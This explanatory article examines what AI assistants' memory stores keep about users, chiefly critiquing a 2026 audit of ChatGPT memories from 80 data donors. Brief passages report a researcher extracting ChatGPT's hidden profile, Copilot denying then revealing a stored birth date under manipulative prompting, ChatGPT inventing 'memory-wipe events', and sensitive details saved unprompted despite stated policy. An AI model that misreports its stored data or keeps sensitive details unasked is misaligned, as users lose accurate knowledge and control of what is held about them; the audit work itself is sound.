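# What AI assistants' memory stores infer and keep about their users

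## What a memory store is and how it can be inspected

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika keep notes about the people who use them and draw on those notes in later conversations. Developers call this feature memory, and most switch it on by default. It spares users from explaining their job, diet or half-finished project in every new chat. It also lets something a person typed once, for one purpose, shape an answer about something else months later. Researchers have only recently begun to examine the notes themselves, in real users' accounts and in test accounts, and most of their audits date from 2026.

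During or after a conversation, an AI assistant's memory system saves some text about the user. When the user opens a new conversation, the system places some of that text in the model's context, the input the model processes before it replies. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change between conversations, so without this text a new conversation would start with no trace of the last one. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian and asks in May for dinner ideas, she gets vegetarian recipes because a line such as "User is vegetarian" comes before her question in the context.

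A memory store is everything an assistant keeps about a user outside the model's weights and can use in a later conversation. The definition is broad because assistants can draw on more than short notes. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail.

### Three designs

ChatGPT's original memory store is a list of saved memories, each a one-sentence note about the user. A typical entry records that the user lives in Seattle. The model adds each entry separately by calling a tool named "bio". Tools are functions that the model can call during a conversation, for instance to search the web or make an image. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's blog post from 2025, shows that the entries appear, numbered and dated, under the heading "Model Set Context"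 in the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's first message.

OpenAI launched this list in April 2024. In 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* said the list had depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The company's help page says ChatGPT may also save details as useful context without being asked, and the audits found that nearly all entries are saved this way.

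In April 2025 OpenAI added a chat-history profile, a description of the user that the system compiles in the background from past conversations. The company calls this process "dreaming". Embrace The Red got the model to print the early version of the profile. It contained notes on how the user likes answers formatted, summaries of topics going back more than a year, and a list of "insights" such as the user's name, profession and city. Most of the insights had a confidence tag, which was always "high". The profile also included the user's own messages from about 40 recent chats, without ChatGPT's replies, and usage data, including the account's age, the average message length and whether the screen was in dark mode. At that time users could not read or edit any of this in their settings.

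The 2026 version of dreaming makes the background profile the main form of memory. OpenAI says the profile updates over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went there. Users can now read and correct a summary of the profile, and some can switch back to the older list. The large studies of real ChatGPT users use data from before this change, so they describe the list that bio wrote, and their findings apply to the profile only by extension.

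Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a third method, in which Claude writes a set of topics during the conversation, either unprompted or when the user says "remember this". Each topic is a text that the user can open, edit or delete in the settings. Claude doesn't save topics on health, religion and similar matters unless the user opts in. Until the recent redesign, Claude's memory was closer to ChatGPT's profile, with a single synthesis of past chats that the system refreshed every 24 hours. Some enterprise customers still have that version. Paying users can also have Claude search old conversations, which adds text to the context only when a search finds it.

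These designs differ in how easily an auditor can trace an entry to its source. A bio entry is written right after a particular user message, which a researcher can find in the conversation file. A background profile draws on many conversations at once, so a line in it often can't be traced to any single message, and nobody asked for the line to be written.

### Who started an entry, and where its content came from

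Saved memories differ in who initiated them and where their content came from. A system-initiated memory is an entry the assistant wrote without being asked to remember anything; otherwise the user requested it. A stated memory repeats or summarises what the user said, while an inferred memory goes beyond it. Even researchers who measure the two distinctions separately can confuse them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes unrequested saving as "unilateral inference by the system", although most of the unrequested entries it examined restated something the user had written.

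All four combinations are possible.

| Who started it | Source of the content | User's message | Resulting entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Stated | Remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July | User is traveling to Singapore in July |
| User | Inferred | Remember that I can't eat gluten | User has coeliac disease |
| System | Stated | I prefer work life balance | User prefers work-life balance |
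| System | Inferred | Give me bands like Nirvana | User likes Nirvana |

The Singapore request is OpenAI's example. The messages about work-life balance and Nirvana come from Dash and colleagues, who show ChatGPT saving a memory after each. The gluten example is invented, but it shows that an assistant can save an inference even when the user asks it to remember something. The user asked for a dietary note, and the assistant saved a diagnosis that may be wrong.

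The answers to the two questions also affect what a user might object to. Someone who objects to a memory that the system chose to save from their own statements is objecting that it kept a true fact, while someone who objects to an inferred memory may be objecting that it is false or that they never disclosed it to anyone.

Neither distinction is exact in practice. To decide who started an entry, Dash and colleagues searched the preceding user message for trigger words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". This search will miss a request phrased as "keep in mind", and it can wrongly count a question about how to save a spreadsheet as a request. To classify the source of the content, they had a language model grade each entry as directly stated (5), paraphrased (4), logically inferred (3), weakly supported (2), or unsupported or contradicted (1). Grades 4 and 5 correspond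 to stated memories. The rest are inferred in the broad sense, although the lowest grade also includes entries whose real source, such as an uploaded file, was not available to the grader.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) draws the boundary differently, reserving the word "memory" for facts extracted from what the user said and treating conclusions about the user as a separate second step. Deployed stores do not keep the two separate, as the Nirvana entry shows.

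### What the law counts as personal and as sensitive

Several audits take their categories from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (Article 4(1)). Read literally, this covers every entry in a named account's memory store, even a preference for bullet points. The audits count as personal data only entries whose own wording contains a name, a location, an employer or something comparable, so their percentages do not measure the share of a store that the law protects.

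Special-category data is the subset of personal data listed in Article 9(1). It includes data that reveals a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, or trade union membership. It also includes genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The article prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The most familiar exception is explicit consent.

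In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether data count as sensitive when they reveal a trait only indirectly. Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to file declarations of interests that could name a spouse or partner, and an ethics authority published much of their content online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader can deduce sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing data which indirectly disclose sexual orientation is processing of special-category data. This reasoning ought to cover memories an assistant infers about traits the user never stated, because an entry that records a deduced trait is more explicit than a name from which somebody might deduce it. However, the judgment concerned a public website, not an assistant's private notes.

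California law addresses sensitive inferences less directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act expressly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer's characteristics or preferences. Its separate definition of sensitive personal information has no such clause, but it covers information that reveals, among other things, ethnic origin or religious belief, and information that a business collects and analyses about health or sexual orientation. An inferred religion in a user profile is therefore personal information, and arguably sensitive personal information as well.

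Article 15 of the GDPR has made much of the research possible. It gives people the right to find out whether an organisation is processing data about them, to see those data and, under its third paragraph, to receive a copy.

### Three ways to look inside

Data donation is a research method in which users obtain their own data from a company and give it to researchers. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT histories from 80 people who had used their right of access. They searched the files for messages in which the bio tool reported that it had updated the model's context. From each one, they followed a "parent" field back to the model's message, which contains the text of the entry, and then to the user message just before it. Of the three methods, only data donation routinely pairs an entry with whatever prompted it, so it gives the best evidence of who started an entry and whether the user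 had stated its content.

The file still has limits. It records entries as they were written, so it may not match the current list if the user has since deleted some in the settings. Background profiles leave no bio message. Donors and research teams also alter the material. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes a panel of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who supplied files from OpenAI's built-in export. According to *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same panel, a script on the donor's own machine removes names and email addresses before upload, so any count of names in these files is likely to be too low. The donors were also a convenience sample, paid for their histories, and people with the most to hide may well have declined.

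The number of entries depends on how one reads the files. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed 7,051 memory logs from 766 users. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, counted 12,112 unique memories, also from 766 users. The identical number of users suggests that the donors were the same. If so, the counts differ because the two analyses defined an entry differently.

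The settings page is the simplest place to look, and the only one most users will ever try. It displays the visible memory, which shows the current state of the store, including entries from conversations the user has since deleted. But an entry usually appears without the exchange that produced it, so the page is poor evidence of whether the user or the assistant initiated it. The page can also be incomplete by design, as OpenAI acknowledges of its memory summary.

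The remaining method is to question the assistant. Recoverable memory consists of the details from earlier conversations that an assistant states when questioned in a new one, whether or not the settings show them. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) used this method on five assistants, first asking a general question about what the assistant remembered about the user, then asking about attributes one at a time. The wording matters a great deal. On test accounts that had never asked ChatGPT to remember anything, the general question revealed 26 of 83 attributes, while the settings page, the general question and the specific questions together revealed 67.

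An assistant's answers about its own memory can leave out stored information or include false details. Copilot denied having the user's birth date when Jarin and colleagues asked for it directly, then disclosed it in response to a more manipulative prompt, so a denial does not prove that the store is empty. When Embrace The Red asked ChatGPT to outline its own context, the reply mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened, and other printouts listed details from the background profile as saved memories.

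Jarin and colleagues accounted for the assistant's invented answers by using synthetic personas, which are fictional users whose traits researchers feed to a test account. They gave each persona rare but plausible values, so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess. In one condition, they also deleted the chat history to separate what the assistant had saved from what it could look up in old conversations. This method is less realistic than studying actual users. Testing a persona that discloses 83 attributes in a batch of scripted chats shows what an assistant can keep, but not how much it has kept about ordinary people.

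### Counting entries and counting users

Audits report their findings as a share of entries or as a share of users, and the two figures can differ widely. For example, if four users had ten entries between them, and the only entries about health were seven belonging to one user, health information would appear in 70% of entries but affect only 25% of users.

| User | Entry | Started by | Content | Special-category |
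|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prefers short answers | System | Stated | No |
| A | Is learning Python | System | Stated | No |
| A | Has type 1 diabetes | User | Stated | Yes |
| A | Is planning a trip to Lisbon | System | Stated | No |
| B | Works in logistics | System | Stated | No |
| B | Attends a mosque on Fridays | System | Stated | Yes |
| B | Enjoys home brewing | System | Inferred | No |
| C | Always give measurements in metric | User | Stated | No |
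| C | Is probably depressed | System | Inferred | Yes |
| D | Is writing a wedding speech | System | Stated | No |

Three of the ten entries (30%) contain special-category data, and they belong to three of the four users (75%). Inferred memories make up 20% of entries and affect 50% of users. If those three special-category entries all belonged to user A, the entry rate would still be 30%, but the user rate would drop to 25%. The user rate also depends on who is counted, and would fall from 75% to 60% if the total included a fifth user who has memory switched on but no entries yet.

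Real stores show the same gap between the share of entries and the share of users affected, on a larger scale. Dash and colleagues found special-category data in 7% of entries but in the stores of 54% of participants. The 54% must be a share of the 65 participants who had any entries, because the paper also reports personal data for 91% of participants, and 91% of all 80 would be about 73 people. As a share of all 80, the figure is about 44%. Garimella found identifying details about other people in 5.8% of entries and in the stores of 205 of 766 users, or 27%.

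If a share *p* of all entries is sensitive, and sensitive entries fall at random among users with *n* entries each, the share of users with at least one sensitive entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Participants with entries in the study by Dash and colleagues averaged about 32 each. With *p* at 7%, the formula gives about 90% of them a sensitive entry. The actual share was 54%, so sensitive entries cluster in certain people's stores, the stores differ widely in size, or, most likely, both.

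The entry rate better indicates how selective the system is when it writes. The user rate is closer to what a person wants to know about their own account, but it rises with use because each additional entry could contain something sensitive. Dash and colleagues accepted only donors with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so a casual user's chance of having a sensitive entry is probably lower than the 54% found among those donors. The chance may be a good deal higher for someone who has talked to ChatGPT every day for two years.

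## What ChatGPT saved about 80 data donors

Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote 96% of the memories they examined without a request from the user, a figure that newspapers in several languages have repeated. It comes from 2,050 entries belonging to 65 people and depends on a search for a handful of English words. Even after a generous correction for the weaknesses of that search, ChatGPT still started most of the entries. The figures on sensitive and psychological content need more caution, because a language model assigned the labels and some labels cover more than their names suggest.

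### The donors and their files

The 80 donors are among the 300 people whose ChatGPT histories make up InVivoGPT, a collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Donors uploaded their files to the researchers' own site between July 2025 and January 2026. They were paid $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 more for optional files. The researchers did not collect the file that holds a user's name, phone number and email address.

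Dash and colleagues do not explain why they used these 80 of the 300 donors. Of the 80, 58 were men and 53 were under 35. Twenty-seven lived in the United States and 48 in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

Dash and colleagues traced each of the bio tool's reports back to the message that triggered it and found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations, from 65 of the donors. The other 15 had no entries, perhaps because some of them had switched memory off. The total counts each time ChatGPT changed its notes, and the bio tool can update or delete a note as well as add one, so a note that ChatGPT later revised may be counted more than once.

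Those 1,058 conversations contain 22,971 user messages, and about one message in 11 led to an entry. The conversations averaged nearly 22 exchanges, while Karnam and colleagues report an average of six across InVivoGPT. The average InVivoGPT donor had 461 conversations, so 80 such donors would have had about 37,000, and only about 3% of those would have produced an entry. The share is low partly because many of the conversations took place before OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024.

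### Who started the entries

The trigger-word search by Dash and colleagues found a match for 84 entries, or 4.1%. They counted the other 1,966 as ChatGPT's own initiative.

Some of the 84 may not be real requests, since words such as "remember" and "save" have everyday uses. The search can also miss requests, either because they are phrased unusually or because it covers only the latest message. For example, a user might write "remember my answers to the next few questions" and then give the answers one at a time, and the search would miss the request behind those answers. The researchers checked their other labels by hand but report no such check for this one.

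Language is probably a bigger problem. The listed search terms are all English, yet the paper classes 30 of the 65 people with entries as mainly non-English users. The search would miss an Italian who typed "ricorda che sono vegetariano" ("remember that I'm vegetarian"). Suppose that half of the entries came from mainly non-English users, that they made requests as often as English speakers did, and that the search missed every one. There would then be about 168 requests, or 8% of entries, and ChatGPT would have started 92%. If the search missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would still have started about 80%. The exact figure of 96% is uncertain, but no plausible error in the search would mean that users started most of the entries.

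The counts by person show the same pattern. Of the 65 people, 25 had at least one entry that matched a trigger word. The other 40 had none, so their lists came entirely from conversations about other things.

ChatGPT could notify users when it saved something they had not asked it to keep. A screenshot in the paper shows the notice "Updated saved memory" after a user wrote that they preferred work-life balance. The Polish technology site Spider's Web wrote in *ChatGPT po cichu analizuje twoją psychikę i wykorzystuje to później* (2026) that automatic saving was an intended feature and did not override a user's refusal. As the Indian newspaper Mint observed, though, a short notice mid-conversation may not tell people what ChatGPT has kept or how it might use it later. OpenAI's claim that the old list relied on "strong cues" fits the data only if a passing remark about work-life balance counts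 as a strong cue.

### Personal and special-category data

Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each entry and the GDPR's definitions, and asked it to classify every piece of information in the entry as ordinary personal data, special-category data or neither. The table gives the results for entries and for people. The health counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Content | Entries | Share of 2,050 entries | People | Share of the 65 with entries | Share of all 80 donors |
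|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 575 | 28% | 59 | 91% | 74% |
| Special-category data | 151 | 7% | 35 | 54% | 44% |
| Health data | about 92 | 4.5% | about 23 | 35% | 29% |

The published percentages of people are shares of the 65 with entries. The charts in the conference paper confirm this by showing 59 people for the 91% and 35 for the 54%.

Dash and colleagues report that health appears in 61% of the 151 special-category entries. That is about 92 entries, or one in 22 of all entries, and an average of four for each of 23 people. One woman described her weight, her symptoms and a high A1C result, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, and asked whether she might have diabetes. ChatGPT saved her age, weight classification, symptoms and test result. It did not save a diagnosis or add anything she had not written. An Italian user's entry recorded rheumatoid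 arthritis.

Sexual orientation came next, in about 10% of the special-category entries (about 15 entries), followed by philosophical beliefs and sex life at 8% each. The paper's percentages imply that ChatGPT had saved something about sexual orientation for 11 of the 65 people and something about sex life for nine. Religion and political opinions were rarer, at 1% and 2% of the entries.

The paper does not break down the sensitive entries by who started them, which matters because OpenAI told users that ChatGPT would not save sensitive details proactively. Even if all 84 requests had concerned special-category data, at least 67 of the 151 special-category entries would have had no matching request. If requests were as common for sensitive matters as for anything else, the number would be about 145.

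The paper reports that names appear in 41% of entries, but only 28% of entries contain any personal data, so the 41% must be a share of that 28%, or about 236 entries. The 28% includes entries with names, jobs and addresses, while 7% of entries contain special-category data, which the GDPR classes as sensitive. The Columbia Journalism Review mistakenly described the 28% as the share of memories containing sensitive data, as did the Argentine news site Infobae in *ChatGPT crea el 96% de los perfiles psicológicos que guarda* (2026).

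### How reliable the 7% is

Two of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen English entries by hand, using the same instructions as GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 88% of the time across the two legal categories. On average, they agreed with GPT-4o 74% of the time, or 73% in the workshop version by Dash and colleagues. When Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to find personal data in the donors' own messages, it was right 79% of the time.

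These figures are little evidence of how well GPT-4o identifies the special categories. If 7% of entries are sensitive, a random 100 would contain about seven of them, too few to show how often GPT-4o overlooks one. Percentage agreement is also a weak test for rare categories, because a labeller who marked every entry "not sensitive" would be right 93% of the time. The average of 74% combines both legal categories, so most of the disagreement could concern ordinary personal data, where it is hard to tell whether a hobby or a job title belongs to someone's "social identity".

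Nobody has measured how often GPT-4o misses sensitive entries or wrongly flags others, so the true share could differ from 7%. Suppose, for illustration, that it misses one sensitive entry in five and wrongly flags 3% of the others. Given the 151 entries it flagged, the true share would be just under 6%. If it instead misses two in five and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share would be about 11%. The 7% figure is best read as somewhere between a few per cent and a little over a tenth.

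False alarms can inflate the share of people affected (54%) more than the share of entries, because one wrong label is enough to count someone as affected. In the first invented case, GPT-4o would wrongly flag 58 entries. If those were scattered over the 65 lists, many people with nothing sensitive saved would count as affected. Missed entries lower the share of people affected, but they matter less for someone with several sensitive entries, since GPT-4o would have to miss them all.

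Some of the published labels are wrong. The researchers gave GPT-4o a fixed list of special categories, but the charts include "gender" and "employment data", which are on neither that list nor the GDPR's. GPT-4o therefore did not always follow its instructions, though very few entries have these labels.

Fiction causes a different kind of error. One entry recorded that someone's occupation had changed to creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user had asked ChatGPT to make the person's job more interesting, so the person was almost certainly a made-up character. GPT-4o saw the entry, described as "a note about a person", without the conversation behind it, and on its own the entry looks like a fact about someone's career. Such cases may not be rare, because Karnam and colleagues found that roleplay was the third most common topic in InVivoGPT, at 6.4% of conversations.

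### The psychological entries

GPT-4o also labelled the entries for references to mental states. Dash and colleagues took seven categories from a review of theory-of-mind tests for young children. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. GPT-4o marked every category it found in an entry, then checked its answers in a second pass. It found at least one category in 52% of entries.

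| Category | Entries | Share of 2,050 entries | People, of 65 | Example of what ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 781 | 38% | 63 | He wants to make meaningful changes in his life |
| Intention | 168 | 8% | 44 | The user wants to work on self-regulation |
| Emotion | 153 | 7% | 30 | The user is lonely at times |
| Belief | 112 | 5% | 28 | The user relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach |
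| Knowledge | 76 | 4% | 34 | The user had not known what a Gantt chart was |
| Perception | 74 | 4% | 22 | Marijuana helps the user slow down |
| Non-literal language | 19 | 1% | 13 | The user compares their hair to a basket of bananas |

The published percentages for the categories are higher because the researchers divide by only the entries with psychological content, which gives 73% for desire and 14% for emotion. Emotions appear in about one in 13 of all the entries ChatGPT saved.

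Infobae reported in its headline that ChatGPT creates 96% of its "psychological profiles" without permission, but the 96% covers all the entries, including the nearly half with no psychological content. Infobae also describes the entries as records about users' personalities, and Mint lists personality traits among the things ChatGPT had saved. Dash and colleagues did not look for personality traits. The phrase "psychological insights", however, comes from their own abstract.

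Calling most of the entries psychological insights overstates what they contain. The instructions to GPT-4o define desire as what a person "wants, wishes, or prefers or their goals", so "User likes Nirvana" counts as psychological, as does a note that somebody prefers short answers. These entries do describe states of mind, but an insight into someone's psychology normally means a conclusion that took some work to reach or that the person had not volunteered. Most of the entries repeat or summarise what the user wrote.

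Roughly 14% to 29% of the entries ChatGPT saved record a mental state other than a want or preference. About 1,066 entries had some psychological content, and 781 of them had the desire label, which leaves roughly 285, or 14% of all entries, with other labels only. Some of the desire entries also refer to emotions or beliefs, and adding them could raise the share to at most 29%. Both figures still include the entries about the Gantt chart and the bananas.

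A smaller set of entries is more sensitive. One recorded a named user's fear of failure, especially over major career decisions, and another recorded a user's loneliness despite having friends and family. There were 153 entries about emotions among 30 people, an average of about five each. A long list of ordinary preferences can also reveal more than any single entry, but the study labelled entries one at a time and did not test what a whole list reveals.

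The researchers also argue that ChatGPT favours durable features of a person, because desires and intentions together make up "nearly 90%" of psychological entries, while emotions and perceptions make up about 20%. These figures add up to more than 100% because one entry can have several labels. Adding desires to intentions counts entries with both labels twice, so their combined share could be anywhere from 73% to 89%. More importantly, nobody measured how long any of these states lasted. Some desires, such as wanting a better cover letter, may pass within a day, and some emotions, such as loneliness, can last for years.

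A simpler explanation for all the preferences is that they are useful for answering the next question. Abhisek Dash gave much the same account in an interview that Infobae quotes. He said advertising platforms wanted to know about people in order to sell to them, while a chatbot needs more information about them to hold an effective conversation.

Human agreement was higher on these seven categories than on the legal ones. Two of the researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time and with GPT-4o 93% of the time. Six of the seven categories are rare, which makes high agreement easier to reach. These figures also measure only whether people and the model apply the definitions alike, not how much a memory reveals. For example, they could all agree that "prefers short answers" is a desire, even though it reveals very little about the user.

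### Rewording a message before ChatGPT sees it

If users rarely start an entry, they influence the list mainly through how they word their messages. Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, around this idea. It uses open-weight language models to predict what ChatGPT would save from a message, then suggests a rewording that does not tie the subject to the user. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting.

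The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the new version revealed less about the user in 94% of cases with one training method and 100% with another. Two of the researchers judged that the answers stayed useful in 87% and 91% of cases. The rewriting also made answers less similar to ChatGPT's original replies. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, answers to the rewritten messages scored 0.57 and 0.63, compared with 0.79 for answers to the users' original messages, sent without the earlier conversation. Someone who asks about diabetes in general terms gets a general answer, and a person with a worrying blood test may need a specific answer more than the added privacy.

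Using the same models, the researchers estimated that if ChatGPT saved something from every message, 32% to 35% of entries would contain personal data, up from 28%. This is probably an overestimate, because the messages they tested were more personal than the donors' ordinary messages. They had already discarded most messages in which GPT-4o found no personal data, which cut the set from 22,971 to 14,834.

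### Sample and date

Even if the 65 people were a random sample, the 54% with special-category data would have a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 66%, and the 35% with health data about 24% to 47%. The sample wasn't random, because it was mostly young men in rich countries who used ChatGPT heavily and were willing to sell their conversations for $5. People who confide in ChatGPT about an illness may be less willing to sell, which would make the health figure too low. The bias towards heavy users has the opposite effect. Garimella later ran a similar audit on a larger and more international group.

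Dash and colleagues do not break the entries down by date or by model. The entries could date from any time between the feature's launch in April 2024 and the end of collection in January 2026, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models several times in that period. The 7% special-category rate could have been steady throughout, or it could be the average of a higher early rate and a lower later one. These figures are therefore not a fair basis for crediting OpenAI with an improvement or blaming it for the lack of one.

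OpenAI had begun to replace the saved-memory list before the Polish and Argentine articles appeared in October 2026. Spider's Web reported that ChatGPT's memory had changed since the study.

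## Which memories were inferred rather than stated

GPT-4o judged that 77% of the entries Dash and colleagues collected restated or paraphrased what the user had written, which leaves 23% that went beyond the user's words. The paper's abstract describes 84% of memories as "directly grounded" in what users wrote. That figure measures how many of an entry's words also occur in the surrounding text, so it is weaker evidence about inference than it seems.

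### Comparing entries with conversations

The researchers compared each memory with four sets of text. The first contained only the message that prompted the memory. The second added the user's earlier messages in the same conversation, the third added the memories ChatGPT had already saved during that conversation, and the fourth added the memories from all the user's past conversations. The paper calls the fourth set the "full user history", but as the paper defines it, the set includes ChatGPT's memories from past conversations and not the user's messages from them.

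They made the comparison in three ways:

- Token overlap is the share of an entry's tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur anywhere in the window.
- Embedding similarity compares meaning. An OpenAI model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. A score of 1 means the closest possible match.
- For the rating, GPT-4o placed each entry on the five-point scale from "directly stated" to "unsupported or contradicted". Its instructions told it not to speculate and to point to the passage that justified its score.

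| Text compared with the entry | Average token overlap | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The message that prompted it | 47% | 3.4 |
| Plus the user's earlier messages in that conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Plus memories saved earlier in that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| Plus memories from all past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

In the largest window, 77% of entries scored 4 or 5. Another 14% scored 3 (logical inference), 5% scored 2 (weak support) and 4% scored 1 (no support). Given the average of 4.25, about 61% of entries must have scored 5 and about 16% must have scored 4.

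Two of the researchers checked 50 entries by hand, ten from each point on the scale. They agreed with each other 99% of the time and with GPT-4o 94% of the time. Taking ten from each point was sensible, because a random 50 would have contained only about two unsupported entries.

The ratings are better evidence than embedding similarity, which averaged at least 0.51 in every window. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how an entry would score against another user's conversation. Contradictory statements about the same subject, such as "User likes Nirvana" and "User can't stand Nirvana", could also score as quite similar.

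### What the 84% measures

The paper defines its overlap measure as a fraction of tokens, so its 84% figure is the average share of an entry's tokens that appear in the largest window. The results section instead says that 84% of entries "show direct string overlap" with the user's history. Every entry could share about 84% of its tokens, or most entries could match completely while a few hardly match at all, so the average doesn't show how many entries are grounded.

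The entry "User likes Nirvana" shows how the measure works. The user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana". The other texts in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Text added to the window | Words of the entry found so far | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me bands like Nirvana" | Nirvana | 33% |
| An earlier message, "My brother likes grunge" | likes, Nirvana | 67% |
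| An old memory, "User likes spicy food" | User, likes, Nirvana | 100% |

The overlap rises from a third to 100%, although neither addition says anything about whether the user likes Nirvana.

Adding text can never lower the overlap, because the larger window still contains every word in the smaller one. Long conversations include nearly all the common words, such as "is", "to" and "wants". ChatGPT also writes its entries in the third person, so the word "user" is rare in people's own messages but common in earlier entries. In a ten-word entry, the rise from 70% to 84% amounts to fewer than two extra matching words, and "user" could be one of them. Dash and colleagues suggest instead that earlier memories influence the wording of later ones. That may also be true, but the overlap figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

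When the researchers added the user's earlier messages, the average rating rose from 3.4 to 4.11. Adding memories from the same conversation raised the overlap by seven points but left the rating at 4.11. Much of the support for an entry is therefore a few messages back, and anyone who checks only the message that prompted the entry will mistake some stated memories for inferred ones.

Token overlap also doesn't measure who a sentence is about. If a parent writes "My son has ADHD" and ChatGPT saves "User has ADHD", the entry is false even though two of its three words match.

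The 77% has a milder version of the same weakness, because GPT-4o could count earlier memories as support. If ChatGPT guesses in March that someone likes Nirvana, then saves a note in June about their taste for Nirvana and Pearl Jam, the March guess makes the June entry look better supported than it is. Without memories from past conversations, the average rating falls by 0.14. If the only changes were ratings falling from 4 to 3, 14% of entries would move from stated to inferred, bringing the inferred share to 37%.

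Other entries look inferred only because GPT-4o lacked their source. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o did not have the file, so it rated the entry unsupported. If every unsupported entry had a source like that, the inferred share would drop to 19%. The true share among these 65 people was probably between a fifth and a little over a third.

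### Turning a request into a preference

GPT-4o rated the Nirvana entry "weakly supported", because asking for similar bands is not the same as saying that one likes Nirvana. Other inferences stayed closer to what the user said. One participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels through his diet. Another asked what a sentence by Schopenhauer meant, and ChatGPT saved that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject. GPT-4o counted both as logical inferences, though few people would object to either. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a case more like the Nirvana entry. Its reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT kept a memory that the reporter didn't care for lentils.

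In each case ChatGPT treated a request as evidence of an interest or a taste, which is usually a good guess. Most people who ask for bands like Nirvana like Nirvana, but some are making a playlist for a friend. Someone who avoids lentils may have an allergy or be cooking for a guest who dislikes them.

The entry "User likes Nirvana" leaves out the uncertainty, so in a later conversation it looks exactly like a fact the user volunteered. The early background profile did have confidence tags, but they were always "high".

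Inferring a trait from a request matters more when the subject is sensitive. Someone who asks how soon an HIV test is reliable may be worried about themselves, helping a friend or writing a leaflet. Dash and colleagues do not say how many of their 151 special-category entries were inferred, but at the overall rate of 23%, about 35 would be. The real number could be lower, because OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT to avoid saving such details unprompted. It could also be higher, because people often approach sensitive subjects indirectly.

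Garimella had GPT-5 label all 12,112 memories in his larger sample as stated or inferred, but his post doesn't report how many fell into each group. So neither study shows how often ChatGPT has recorded a sensitive trait that the user never disclosed.

### Imitating the memory writer

Dash and colleagues also tried to predict what ChatGPT would save, using three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B). In one version they trained each model further on about 87 examples from five donors, and in the other they only put ten examples in the prompt. Given a message and the ones before it, each model had to write the memory that ChatGPT would have written.

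Qwen did best overall. For donors who mainly wrote in English, its predictions averaged a similarity score of 0.68 against ChatGPT's real entries with examples in the prompt, and 0.70 after training. For other donors, the scores were 0.56 and 0.60. Word-matching scores fell much further for these donors, partly because the models often wrote in English where ChatGPT had used the user's own language. Two of the researchers compared predictions with real entries by hand. They rated 84% of the predictions highly similar with examples in the prompt and 78% after training, though they agreed only about 74% of the time.

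A model that needs so few examples is probably just learning to turn the user's message into a short sentence in the third person. Most entries restate what the user wrote, so a plain summariser would do fairly well. The researchers did not test the harder problem of predicting which messages ChatGPT will save anything from. ChatGPT saved nothing from most messages, while the imitators wrote a memory for every message they were given.

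The researchers used those extra predictions to estimate how much ChatGPT leaves out. They gave each predicted memory a novelty score, which was higher the less it resembled the closest of ChatGPT's real entries, and scored the real entries against the predictions in the same way. The predictions averaged about 0.46, and the real entries about 0.1. As one would expect from a much larger set, the predictions covered nearly everything in the real entries and also included much that users' messages revealed but ChatGPT left out.

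Attribution Shield uses the same models to reword questions. GPT-4o judged nearly all the reworded questions to be more private. Two of the researchers also judged 100% of the trained model's rewordings to be more private, and 96% of those from the model with examples in its prompt.

None of these tests shows that ChatGPT would save less. GPT-4o and the researchers judged only the wording of the questions. To compare the answers, the researchers sent questions through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Jarin and colleagues note that such interfaces lack the assistants' long-term memory.

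Rewording a question to remove the disclosure may still leave enough for ChatGPT to infer a memory. "Give me bands like Nirvana" is a general request with no statement about the user, yet ChatGPT saved a preference from it. A general question about strategies for quitting cannabis could likewise become "User is interested in quitting cannabis". To test this directly, researchers could send the original questions from one account and the reworded ones from another, with memory switched on in both, and compare the memories saved in each.

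### Traits inferred only when someone asks

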